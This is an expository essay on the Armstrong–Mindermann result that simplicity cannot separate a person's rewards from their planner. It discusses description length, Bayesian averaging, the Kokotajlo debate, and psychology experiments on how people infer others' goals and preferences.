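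Those estimates are for a change of language, whereas c measures a few operations within one language and could be much smaller. But proven bounds on simple operations aren't always small. As Bauwens and colleagues recount, John Tromp designed a compact language whose universal program takes only 425 bits, yet his bound on the extra bits needed to combine the descriptions of two objects is 1,876. The real number may be far lower, but a bound of that size would allow odds of about 10⁵⁶⁵ to 1 in favour of the true pair, so it wouldn't rule out finding that pair through simplicity.

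For the change of signs, c is probably only a few bits in most languages. *Humans have no values* describes the added length as two minus signs. Which version is shorter may also depend on convention. Economists usually describe people as maximising utility, while control engineers describe machines as minimising cost. A language with a short word for "highest" could therefore rank the two explanations differently from one with a short word for "lowest".

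### Which languages are reasonable?

The theorem fails in some languages. For example, a language could be designed so that the single character 0 stands for Ana's true pair and every other pair takes at least a million bits. Simplicity would then give the right answer, but only because the designer already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by calling a language reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough". This definition assumes much of the conclusion, so the argument depends on whether ordinary programming languages can express the six operations briefly, which they can, since each operation takes a line or two of code.

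There is no agreed way to choose the right language. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, studied a natural proposal that gives a computer less weight if it is hard for other computers to imitate. He imagined a process in which computers imitate one another at random, and looked for the share of time each would occupy in the long run. He proved that no such long-run distribution exists over the set of all computers, though restricting the set can remove some of the arbitrariness.

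The choice of language also tends to matter more for actions than for predictions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts the world with a simplicity prior and uses those predictions to plan. Changing the language alters the known bounds on its prediction error only by a constant, but they found that an unlucky choice can make the agent misbehave drastically. Inferring rewards has a similar weakness, because changing the language can reverse the observer's choice of lunch for Ana without altering any prediction about her.

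### Counting running time

One objection is that a short program can be very slow. To find the best action under "do what you did", the greedy planner has to check each available action, running the person's whole policy each time. With 100 actions, it runs the policy 100 times to produce what one run would have given. A measure that penalised wasted computation might therefore exclude this pair.

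Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Both add the lengths of two programs, one for the planner and one for the reward function. Kt then adds the logarithm of the time taken to compute the policy from the planner and reward function, while KT adds the time itself.

Neither measure excludes the indifferent planner with the zero reward. This planner does not use the rewards, so it takes about as long as running the policy once, and no compatible pair can produce the policy much faster than the fastest suitable program for it. For the greedy pair, Kt adds only about log₂ 100 ≈ 7 bits for the 100 checks. KT penalises the greedy pair more, because it adds the full time of the 99 unnecessary runs.

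To deal with this, Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the source code of the reward function:

1. The program for the reward function has a standard form. It runs the policy in the current state and returns 1 if the result matches the action in question, and 0 otherwise.
2. Before doing anything else, the planner checks whether the reward program has this form.
3. If it does, the planner extracts the policy, runs it once and returns the result. If not, the planner compares the actions in the usual way.

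This planner gives the same output as the greedy planner for every reward function, but when the reward is "do what you did", it runs almost as fast as the policy itself. The same method works for the negated pair. The proof is only a sketch, and one could reasonably object that a planner should respond to rewards, not to how they are programmed. The objection does not apply to the indifferent planner, which does not need this trick.

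*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) gives a good reason to count running time when making predictions. It introduces a prior that favours sequences with short, fast programs. If a sequence follows a fixed rule that a computer can work out in polynomial time, a predictor based on this prior makes only a logarithmic number of errors. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is choosing between explanations that all predict Ana perfectly, so fewer prediction errors can't be a reason to prefer one of them.

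### Limiting one part

Another proposal is to penalise only the complexity of the reward function, on the grounds that people want simple things but pursue them in complicated ways. This selects the zero reward function, which is the simplest, and leaves the indifferent planner to account for all the behaviour. Penalising only the planner's complexity allows the greedy planner, which is about as simple as a planner can be, with a reward function that rewards whatever the person did. In both cases, the unpenalised part can encode the whole policy.

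One could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but other degenerate pairs meet the requirement. Suppose a simple rule divides the person's situations into two groups. In the first group, all rewards are zero and the planner ignores them and returns the person's policy. In the second, the planner is greedy and the reward is 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else. For Ana, the desk could be in the first group and the door in the second. The only nonzero reward is then 1 for the treat at the door, and the planner returns the salad order at her desk even though no reward favours it. Moving the dividing line can split the complexity between the planner and the reward function in almost any proportion.

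Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that such a patchwork may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler. They conclude that no form of simplicity seems sufficient, though they extrapolate this from the measures they tried and do not prove it for every measure. They also say that most people who suggest balancing the two parts do so to get around the result, not because of anything they know about planners or rewards.

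### One explanation or an average

Minimum description length and Bayes' rule handle these ambiguities differently. Suppose an observer has narrowed the possibilities down to the true pair and its negative. Minimum description length selects the shorter one, even if the difference is a single bit. An observer using it orders salads with complete confidence if the true pair is shorter, but orders treats with the same confidence if a change of language makes the negative shorter.

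A Bayesian observer with probability w for R and 1 − w for −R plans for the average reward function, as Ramachandran and Amir's theorem prescribes:

wR + (1 − w)(−R) = (2w − 1)R.

If w is above one half, the average reward has the same best policy as R, so the two observers order the same lunch, but the Bayesian sees smaller differences in reward between lunches. With a one-bit advantage for the true pair, w is 2/3 and the Bayesian works with R/3, which shrinks the salad's lead over the treat from 0.4 to about 0.13. If the salad also carried an agreed penalty of 0.2, the first observer would still order it and the Bayesian wouldn't. With a ten-bit advantage, w is 0.999 and the difference between the two observers almost disappears. If w is exactly one half, the average reward is zero and the Bayesian has no reason to prefer one lunch to another.

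The two approaches can also recommend different policies once the degenerate pairs are included. Suppose the five explanations have these lengths:

| Explanation | Bits | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 296 | 0.756 |
| Greedy planner, "do what you did" | 298 | 0.189 |
| True pair | 300 | 0.047 |
| Negated greedy pair | 303 | 0.006 |
| Negated true pair | 305 | 0.001 |

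Minimum description length selects the zero reward, so this observer has no advice for Ana. The zero reward adds nothing to the Bayesian's average, however probable it is. The indifferent planner is also compatible with every other reward function, but these average to zero under a prior that gives R and −R equal probability. The explanations with opposite signs partly cancel, leaving about 0.18 times "do what you did" plus 0.05 times the true rewards. Both terms favour the salad at the desk, but they favour different options at the door. The treat's total there is higher by 0.16, so the Bayesian endorses exactly what Ana already does.

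The true pair wouldn't have to be much simpler to change this. At the door, it gives one choice a lead of 0.4, while "do what you did" gives the other a lead of 1. The true pair therefore needs 2.5 times the weight, which means a description about 1.3 bits shorter than the greedy pair's. But this figure depends on the scale of the rewards. If Ana's true rewards were a hundred times smaller, which wouldn't change what she should eat, the description would have to be about 8 bits shorter. Since c may be tens or hundreds of bits, the choice of description language and reward units could decide the outcome by itself.

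A Bayesian can also arrive at "do what you did" without preferring short descriptions. Lazzati and Metelli derived the average reward for a perfect planner from a prior that treats policies equally. On the states the person visits, this average is the same as the reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. For Ana, it gives 1 to the salad at the desk and 1 to the treat at the door.

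The two results start from different assumptions, since Lazzati and Metelli's observer knows the planner and is uncertain only about the reward function. If Ana planned perfectly, repeating her choices would be the best anyone could do for her. But she doesn't plan perfectly, and following the average reward means buying the treat at the door. If the observer also thought she might be perfectly anti-rational, with probability 1 − w, the average reward would be (2w − 1) times "do what you did", by the same cancellation as before. Neither an observer who avoids favouring any policy nor one who looks for a short description of the policy has a way to tell the actions Ana would defend from those she would call mistakes.

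## Is the true account of a person more complex than the wrong ones?

The theorem allows the true pair to be the shortest explanation of a person's behaviour, in which case an observer who prefers short descriptions will find it. If the true pair is hundreds of bits longer than the degenerate pairs, the observer will dismiss it.

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early draft of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that the degenerate pairs are generally simpler than any reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. In the draft they submitted to NIPS, they derived this claim from the assumption that describing the policy together with the person's biases takes many more bits than describing the policy alone. One reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, but found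 their explanation convincing after reading their response. The published paper presents the claim as a conjecture and supports it with mostly qualitative arguments.

A program that outputs a planner and a reward function can also output the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Somebody who already had that shortest program would need only a few extra bits to write down any of the degenerate pairs, since a few operations turn the policy into any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair would require many extra bits.

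### Three reasons for a large gap

Their first reason is that human biases are complex. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A reasonable pair has to include how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people underestimate this complexity because judging one another comes so easily to them. Social skills also feel simple but are very hard to program.

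Every explanation of a person's behaviour has to reproduce its details. Ana's policy includes what she would bid for chocolate and for wine after hearing any number, so the indifferent planner needs the same figures as the true one. Intricate behaviour therefore makes all the explanations longer without changing the difference in length between them. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this, and write that the key question is whether a reasonable pair of planner and reward function needs information beyond the policy.

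The second argument that the true account is more complex is that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions in a survey can change what people say about their own values. Anyone who settles on one pair of reward function and decision process has therefore made many choices that the policy does not determine, and each choice takes bits to record.

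Armstrong counts such bits in *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*. A person bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The announcer first mentions either 60 or 0 at random, then describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark).

| Number mentioned | Bid for milk chocolate | Bid for dark chocolate |
|---|---|---|
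| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The obvious explanation is that the person values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and that the number biases each bid by €10. They may instead enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard, which would make the shift a taste rather than a bias. The words "sweet" and "sour" may have no effect, or they could really change how much the person enjoys the chocolate. The person could also prefer dark chocolate but be misled by the words into bidding €10 too much for milk and €10 too little for dark. Two readings of the number and three of the words give six pairs that produce the same bids, so choosing one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

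Psychologists have recorded hundreds of biases. If a hundred of them each need a separate yes-or-no ruling on whether they really are biases, the rulings take 100 bits, and a simplicity prior puts odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to one against the true pair of planner and reward function. If a single rule covers them all, such as "an influence is a bias if the person would rather be free of it", the hundred rulings take no more bits than the rule does, though the rule may be hard to write as a program. How much more complex the true account is than the wrong ones therefore depends on how much pattern there is in the rulings, as well as how many there are.

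Disagreement among judges can also support either answer. If a thousand pairs are all reasonable by somebody's standards, specifying a particular one takes about ten bits, but an observer who would accept any of them needs only the one with the shortest description.

The third reason is that nobody has found a simple way to get from a policy to a reasonable pair, although people have argued about rationality for thousands of years. Philosophers have proposed reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgements until the two agree, but it remains vague and disputed. Economists' theory of revealed preference is explicit, but it assumes that people choose rationally, whereas somebody can fail to reach an achievable goal without wanting to fail.

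How strongly this failure counts against a simple recipe depends on how likely people were to have found one by now if it existed. If the chance was 90%, their failure cuts the odds that one exists to a tenth of what they were. If it was 10%, the odds fall only to nine tenths. The 10% figure seems closer to the truth, because at least one candidate recipe is easy to state but impossible to follow. It is to find the shortest program that generates everything the person would do, and see whether that program consists of a planner and a reward function. Nobody has a person's whole policy, and no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

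Another NIPS reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without an experiment involving any humans. The paper does cite many psychology experiments, which establish that people are biased and that judges disagree, but none of them measures the difference in complexity between the true account of a person and the wrong ones.

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepts the theorem but thinks the arguments for the conjecture are very weak. He argues that they don't rule out what he calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that no way of generating a person's policy has a shorter description than the true pair.

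If the hypothesis holds, the shortest way to write Ana's policy is "apply this planner to these rewards". Each degenerate pair has to contain the policy, so it contains the true pair plus some extra description. An observer who went through the explanations from shortest to longest would reach the true pair first. Kokotajlo doesn't believe the hypothesis. He claims only that all three reasons are compatible with it. He is plainly right about the first two, since the shortest available explanation can still be very complex and settle many questions that the behaviour leaves open.

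A commenter replied that any policy has many decompositions of about the same complexity as the correct one. If there are N of them, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is roughly 1/N, which is close to zero. Kokotajlo answered that a search for simplicity is not a random draw. If T* is a theory T with an added twist, T* is longer than T, so the search stops at T.

The arithmetic supports him, as long as the true pair is the T. Suppose a code describes each explanation by a base followed by a codeword for a twist, and spends one bit on "no twist". A codeword of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, and if no codeword is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. "No twist" has a weight of 1/2, so all the twisted versions of a base together cannot outweigh the plain one. But the same is true of any other base, including a program that generates Ana's behaviour with no planner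 or reward function in it.

It seems doubtful that human behaviour has such a program. The same commenter would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove what they did. Kokotajlo has a similar worry. He expects that a better theory of the brain will describe many interacting parts, and that people will then argue over which parts a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. The parts to be faithful to would be the reward function and the parts to improve on would be the planner, but the theory would not determine which parts are which.

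He also describes a stranger way the hypothesis could fail. A universe with very simple laws might contain beings who simulate ours and write out his policy in enormous letters. A program that runs that universe until the letters appear and then reads them could be shorter than any description of his mind. He suspects that a measure which also counts running time would suit finite minds better. Armstrong replied that the theorem covers such measures too. It does, with the reservations in the previous section, but it doesn't establish whether the true pair is the best one under such a measure.

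Kokotajlo's most persuasive example is a person who professes to care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective causes. One explanation is that they want the poor to be better off and have a special excuse for each oddity. A shorter one is that they want other people to think they care. Many of us would accept the second explanation because it is simpler, and so would be using simplicity to infer what the person wants.

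Simplicity does seem to work here, but both explanations rest on the assumption that the person is fairly good at getting what they want. Without that assumption, an observer would have to consider a third explanation, that the person wants to do exactly what they did, which accounts for any odd behaviour without further assumptions. In an early draft, Armstrong and Mindermann make the same criticism of Evans and colleagues' experiments on temptation: the experiments allowed only six planners, none of them anti-rational, so it was no surprise that the inference went well.

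### Does a table of biases take extra bits?

Armstrong answered Kokotajlo with a more precise version of the second reason. Any planner-reward pair determines how much the person loses in each situation by acting as she does. The table shows these losses for Ana's two lunches, with rewards of 1 for the salad and 0.6 for the treat, ignoring the delay as before.

| Explanation | Loss at her desk | Loss at the bakery door |
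|---|---|---|
| True pair | 0 | 0.4 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy planner, "do what you did" | 0 | 0 |
| Negated greedy pair | 1 | 1 |
| Negated true pair | 0.4 | 0 |

The losses are the same everywhere for the three degenerate pairs, but they vary for the true pair, and a table of them over a whole life would be enormous. Since the true pair determines both the policy and this table, its description must be at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Armstrong compares two compressed files, one that unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and another that unpacks into the same picture and a second detailed one. The second file has to be larger if its second picture is at least partly independent of the first.

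Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumes what it is trying to prove, and the objection is sound. The second file is larger only if the second picture is independent of the first. Under his hypothesis it isn't, because the shortest program for Ana's policy already contains her planner and her rewards. One more instruction, "compare what she did with the best she could have done", then produces the whole table. Even if she passed a million bakeries and the table had a million different entries, the instruction would be the same length.

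He made the same point about information in general. The rule for factorials carries more information than the list 1, 2, 6, 24, because only the rule determines the next number. Yet for a long enough list, the rule is also the shortest way to write the list down. This part of the dispute has a mathematical answer. A pair contains more information than the policy, but that does not make it appreciably longer.

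Armstrong conceded that a simple route from the policy to the bias table might exist, but said that someone would have to give grounds for thinking so, and that the failure to find such a route so far is evidence against it. This argument relies on the third reason again, so it has the same weakness. The bias table also doesn't help distinguish the true pair from its negative, whose table is just as complex.

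### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo also objects that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that simplicity cannot lead us to the laws of nature, a conclusion few philosophers of science would accept. In this analogy, the laws of physics replace the planner, the initial conditions of the universe replace the reward function, and the entire history of the universe replaces the policy. Applying the laws to the initial conditions gives the history, but so do degenerate pairs. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law stating that this history happens, or they could be the history itself, with laws that do nothing. Each of these pairs can be written using the shortest description of the history, so neither is much longer than the shortest pair. The three reasons also apply, since physics is complicated, its laws settle questions that the history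 leaves open, and physicists haven't finished.

Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to working out a person's policy. Splitting that policy into a planner and a reward function is a further step. He argued that physicists with unlimited data and perfect reasoning would have solved their problem, but someone with the same advantages observing a person would still have to choose a planner and a reward function.

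Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which they could not learn from a complete record of events. His example is whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if somebody had posted the launch codes on the Internet. Under the law "this history happens", changing the initial conditions would not change later events, so posting the codes would have been harmless.

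Commenters suggested several ways to avoid the problem in physics. One noted that a program for predicting sequences can handle such questions without separating laws from conditions. Someone could append to the data a recording of a person posting the codes, and the program would predict what comes next. Another commenter pointed to experiments, in which people create the conditions they are curious about. Kokotajlo objected that an experiment only shows what happens in the actual world.

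The best reply came from a commenter who looked at how often each part gets used. A law of physics turns one state into the next, and history contains countless examples of this. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, but an observer sees only one policy and never the reward function. To learn what Ana's planner does, we would need to see it work on other rewards.

Changing her rewards, say by paying her two euros to take the hill street, works only if we know that she wants money. An observer who doesn't know that has only seen what she does in one more situation. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem by telling their program the rewards in some of the tasks, which supplied the missing examples from a source other than behaviour.

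The analogy also fails when signs are reversed. Kokotajlo argued that if simplicity cannot distinguish a pair from its negative, it cannot distinguish any theory from a version in which two inversions cancel out. This is mathematically correct. Physicists could call electrons positive and protons negative, adjust their equations, and make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the point with general relativity and a rival theory that agrees with it on every possible observation. No evidence will ever change the two theories' relative probability, but this doesn't matter for prediction. It does matter for a reward function, because somebody is going to act on it and the two signs lead to opposite actions.

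### What people say about themselves

Another commenter thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem, because they use so little of the evidence. People talk about their own motives, which gives us a kind of evidence that physics lacks. They say things like "if I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching television", and they deny that they want nothing. The commenter argued that an explanation consistent with these remarks cannot be degenerate, so simplicity might suffice, at least in familiar situations.

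Armstrong replied that a remark is an action, and that an observer has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. In the theorem, Ana's remarks are already part of her policy. The indifferent planner makes her say that she regrets the treat, just as it makes her buy it. To get further, the observer must assume that what she says about her wants is mostly true, a normative assumption that a later section evaluates.

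An observer who tries to settle the matter by experiment has to make similar assumptions. In the chocolate auction, the observer could let the bidder choose which number the announcer mentions. A bidder who enjoys naming a price near that number should choose 0, so that they can enjoy naming a low price. A bidder who is merely biased would choose the price they already meant to bid, or any number if they were unaware of the bias. If the bidder chooses as a biased person would, the account without bias needs another peculiar taste to explain the choice, and it starts to seem far-fetched.

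*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* grants that the true account can look simpler than full rationality, but only to somebody who already assumes that people want money and are fairly good at getting it. Armstrong argues that without these assumptions, full rationality remains the simpler account however many experiments the observer runs. He cites the theorem for this, but the theorem shows only that full rationality is within c bits of the shortest account, and it is still a conjecture that full rationality is shorter than the true account.

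### How much is missing?

Armstrong told Kokotajlo that the three degenerate pairs do not worry him much, since two bits of information would rule them out. But other pairs that are almost as bad would take their place, and ruling those out would take more information. By the end, the observer would have specified the true pair by hand.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) also describes an optimistic scenario in which a few normative assumptions are enough to identify what people want. For instance, somebody might label a few examples of bias and let the machine infer the rest. If a program could turn a policy and a few such labels into a reasonable pair, then the policy, program and labels would together describe that pair, so the gap could be no larger than the program and labels combined.

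The conjecture could therefore be true without being a great practical obstacle. If the gap were 10,000 bits, a simplicity prior would put odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to one against the true pair, and no observer relying on simplicity would consider it. But 10,000 bits is about 1,250 characters of text, which fits on a page, so the difficulty would be knowing what to write.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that a preference for simple models cannot rule out models of people as anti-rational. It suggests assuming instead that people are resource-rational, meaning they make good use of limited time and memory, and says this may avoid the problem. If it does, that is because assuming "good use" excludes anti-rational planners, however short their descriptions are.

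### Is there a true pair to find?

The discussion so far assumes that there is a true pair, which Armstrong denies in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. In his view, a person's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's intentional stance treats a thing as an agent in order to predict it. Armstrong's "preference stance" treats it as an agent in order to find out what would satisfy it, and the stance that predicts best may not serve this purpose. A superintelligent machine could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, and in his view it would not be wrong.

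On this view, the gap in complexity is how much information it takes to specify human standards of rationality, beyond what the policy already implies. Armstrong and Mindermann reason this way when they define a reasonable planner-reward pair by human judgement and then argue that human judgement is complex.

Veedrac, a forum user whose comment prompted the post, finds this hard to believe. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denies that preference has made a factual mistake. Only the function used to represent the preference is arbitrary. Temperature is similar. A scale can run upwards or downwards, and we can't use simplicity to decide which, but some things are still hotter than others. Anders Celsius's original scale ran downwards, with water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100.

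We can find out which of two objects is hotter without knowing which way Celsius's scale ran, because heat flows from the hotter object to the colder. For wants, we would need something besides behaviour to fix the direction in the same way. Veedrac proposes feelings, arguing that we seem to know which mental states are good and which are bad, so there must be something to know. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns an observer who has only the policy. But an observer who could also see Ana's mental states would still have to work out which were enjoyment and which were suffering. Veedrac expects that an observer who understood minds well enough could do so. Armstrong thinks that people would first have to build their own way of understanding one another into the observer.

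## What do people assume when they infer one another's wants?

People often agree about what somebody wants after watching her for a few seconds. Her behaviour alone can't explain this agreement, because any reward function could have produced that behaviour under some planner. People must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they pursue it. To identify these assumptions, psychologists show many people the same behaviour and compare their judgements with the predictions of Bayesian models with known priors.

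### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot moving across a 17-by-9 grid. They told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A was in the upper right corner, B was in the lower right corner, and C was in one of four other places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

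The researchers compared these ratings with the posteriors of four observers. All four assume that every step has a cost proportional to its length, that the costs end when the alien reaches its goal, and that the alien is Boltzmann-rational. They differ only in their priors over goals:

- **Fixed goal:** the alien has one goal and keeps it, so any detour is noise.
- **Changing goals:** after each step, the alien may switch to another goal with a certain probability.
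- **Subgoals:** the alien may intend to pass through some other square on the way to its final goal.
- **Latest move:** the goal can change freely at every step, so only the last move counts. This is a simple rule of thumb, that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and rated what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a single visible goal up to four times, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each observer's answers and the participants' average answers.

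| Prior over goals | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The figures in the first column look close because most paths were easy to interpret. The observers' ratings differed mainly at the tenth and eleventh steps when the wall had a gap, both when the alien had gone through the gap and when it had gone around the wall. For example, in some animations the alien walked around the wall, although using the gap would have been quicker if it were heading for B. By the tenth step, its recent moves fitted A and B equally well, but the participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The latest-move observer rated them about equal. If the alien then turned towards B, the participants switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal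 observer still rated A higher.

The fixed-goal observer also had to assume much noisier aliens, fitting the ratings best with β = 0.5, compared with 2 for changing goals and 2.5 for subgoals. This is the earlier trade-off between slips and extra clauses in the reward function, since an observer who allows richer goals has less behaviour to attribute to error.

Participants who looked back over a whole path often thought that the alien had first wanted one thing and then another. The fixed-goal and subgoal observers can't represent this, because they assign one overall goal to the entire path. But the assumption that goals change didn't match how participants predicted future routes. An observer that explains a detour as a passing change of mind predicts more arbitrary changes next time, whereas participants expected the alien to visit the same square again.

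No prior won in all three tasks. In each one, however, the prior that best matched the participants also gave the highest probability to the movements they had seen. Baker and colleagues suggest that people use Bayesian reasoning to choose a type of goal as well as a particular goal. (Orseau and colleagues' triangle similarly looked like an agent only once they allowed its goal to change.)

All four observers used the same kind of planner, and participants in the first experiment already knew from the instructions that the aliens were moving towards goals. The experiments therefore show which goals people consider once they assume that an agent pursues its goals fairly efficiently, but don't test that assumption against alternatives, such as an alien that runs away from what it wants.

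### How much does a choice reveal?

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked 85 students to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. The items were sweets for 43 students and electric shocks to different parts of the body for the other 42, who judged how well the chooser tolerated X instead.

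The model adds up the rewards of the items in each option and applies the Boltzmann formula to the totals, with β = 1. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward for X from the choice. The prior for each item's reward is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 4 for sweets or −4 for shocks.

In a simplified version, a sweet has a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, and a shock has a reward of −1 or −2 with the same probabilities. The table gives the expected reward for X after a single choice.

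| Chosen | Rejected | X is a sweet | X is a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 | −1.40 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 | −1.24 |
| X | A | 1.51 | −1.29 |
| X | A, B (separate options) | 1.56 | −1.25 |

The choice in the first row adds nothing to the prior, because the chooser would have got X either way. In the second row, taking two sweets instead of one reveals little about the chooser, since almost anybody would do it, but somebody who accepts two shocks instead of one must find them fairly tolerable. The choices are the same in both columns, so the inferences differ only because observers already believe that sweets are pleasant and shocks are not.

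A belief like this can also distinguish a planner-reward pair from its negative, which simplicity could not do. If someone regularly takes two sweets instead of one, an observer who is sure that sweets are pleasant can rule out that they are choosing what they like least.

The correlation between the model's ranking and the students' average ranking was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. Jern and colleagues also tested a version based only on how probable the choice would be if X were the chooser's favourite, and its correlations were −0.51 and −0.28. This version doesn't account for other explanations, so unlike the students, it gives a high rank to somebody who takes the only bag on offer.

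A model with bell-shaped noise did about as well as the Boltzmann formula, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.90, so the results do not single out the Boltzmann formula. A model in which the probability of a choice rises linearly with its reward had correlations of 0.96 for sweets but only 0.71 for shocks.

In another experiment, 30 people compared pairs of records of other people's choices. They thought a repeated choice was stronger evidence of a preference than a single one, although repetition would add no information if they expected others to choose perfectly. In all eight comparisons, they favoured the record that a model of noisy choice ranks higher, whereas a model of perfect choice ranks the two equally. They seem to assume that choices contain some randomness, though Jern and colleagues doubt that anybody would expect it in a choice between $10 and $20.

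The students agreed less about shocks than about sweets. The average correlation between one student's ranking and the group's was 0.90 for sweets and 0.76 for shocks. For 21 of the 39 students whose shock rankings the researchers analysed, a rule based on a single feature, such as the number of shocks accepted, fitted better than the Bayesian model. The best-fitting feature varied from student to student, so some students may have used their own shortcuts instead of a shared model of choice.

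### Effort and reward

In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that people, from early childhood, expect others to weigh rewards against costs. In their account, a plan's utility is the reward of its outcome minus the cost of its actions. People expect others to choose the plan with the highest utility, and to do nothing if every plan's cost exceeds its reward.

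In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but cookies when the cookies were closer. The children concluded that the puppet preferred crackers and had taken the cookies to save effort. If they had only counted its choices, they would have thought it liked both equally.

The children could also use what a puppet liked to infer how hard an action was for it. They met one puppet that preferred crackers to cookies and another that liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

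Four-year-olds allowed for the possibility that someone might choose without knowing what the options were like. Two puppets each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one of them then said "yuck". The children inferred that this puppet had never seen the fruits before. If they had assumed it was perfectly informed, they would have had to conclude that it wanted something disgusting.

Younger children seem to have parts of the same theory. After infants watch an agent hop over a barrier to reach another agent, they look longer if it keeps hopping once the barrier is gone, which suggests that they expected it to take the direct route. Ten-month-olds appear surprised when somebody looks unhappy after reaching a goal. Expecting people to look pleased when they get what they want would help with the problem of signs. But looking times are indirect evidence, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues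 say that nobody has yet established whether infants have a general idea of cost or only a narrower one, such as the length of a path.

Even with these assumptions, an observer can divide the same behaviour into costs and rewards in several ways, as with Ana's hill and coffee. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume that people start with a prior about which actions are costly and which outcomes are rewarding, and consider other divisions only when the one based on this prior fails to explain the behaviour. In Ana's case, the prior leads the observer to infer correctly that the coffee is the reward, which her behaviour alone could not establish.

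This prior is less accurate about the river path, which Ana enjoys for its own sake. An observer with this prior might infer rewards of −3 for the hill, −1 for the river path and 4.44 for the coffee, which also fit her behaviour perfectly. After the café closes, the observer correctly sends her by the river. But if the city introduced a bus ride with a reward of 0 for Ana, the observer would send her by bus, and she would lose a walk with a reward of 6.

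### Do people expect simple goals?

An observer can explain any path by adding enough subgoals, so people who infer goals need some way to avoid doing this. In the third maze experiment, a small detour did not persuade participants that the alien had a subgoal. They became more confident that it did when the detour was larger, or when the alien passed through the same square from several starting points.

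This apparent preference for simple goals need not mean that people think complicated goals are rare. In the best-fitting version of the subgoal observer, the prior probability that the alien had a subgoal was 0.6. Any particular subgoal was still improbable because there were so many. The grid had 17 by 8 squares, so specifying one takes about 7 bits if all squares are equally likely. A wide range of other probabilities also fitted very well, so the experiment provides little evidence about how common people think subgoals are.

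The goals people make up for themselves provide another kind of evidence. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated 98 of these games by hand into short programs. Each program scores a record of what a player did, so it works as a reward function that can depend on the order of events.

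The games shared many parts. Ignoring which objects were involved, the researchers counted 126 different patterns, such as "the player is not holding the object and it is moving". The five most common accounted for 47.5% of all uses, while half the patterns appeared only once. A code with short names for the common patterns would therefore describe many of the games briefly but need more bits for the unusual parts.

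How plausible a goal seems depends on much besides the length of its description. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls, even though "stack the balls" is as short as "stack the blocks". Davidson and colleagues also mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. His goal is easy to state, but few observers would have guessed it after watching him park twice.

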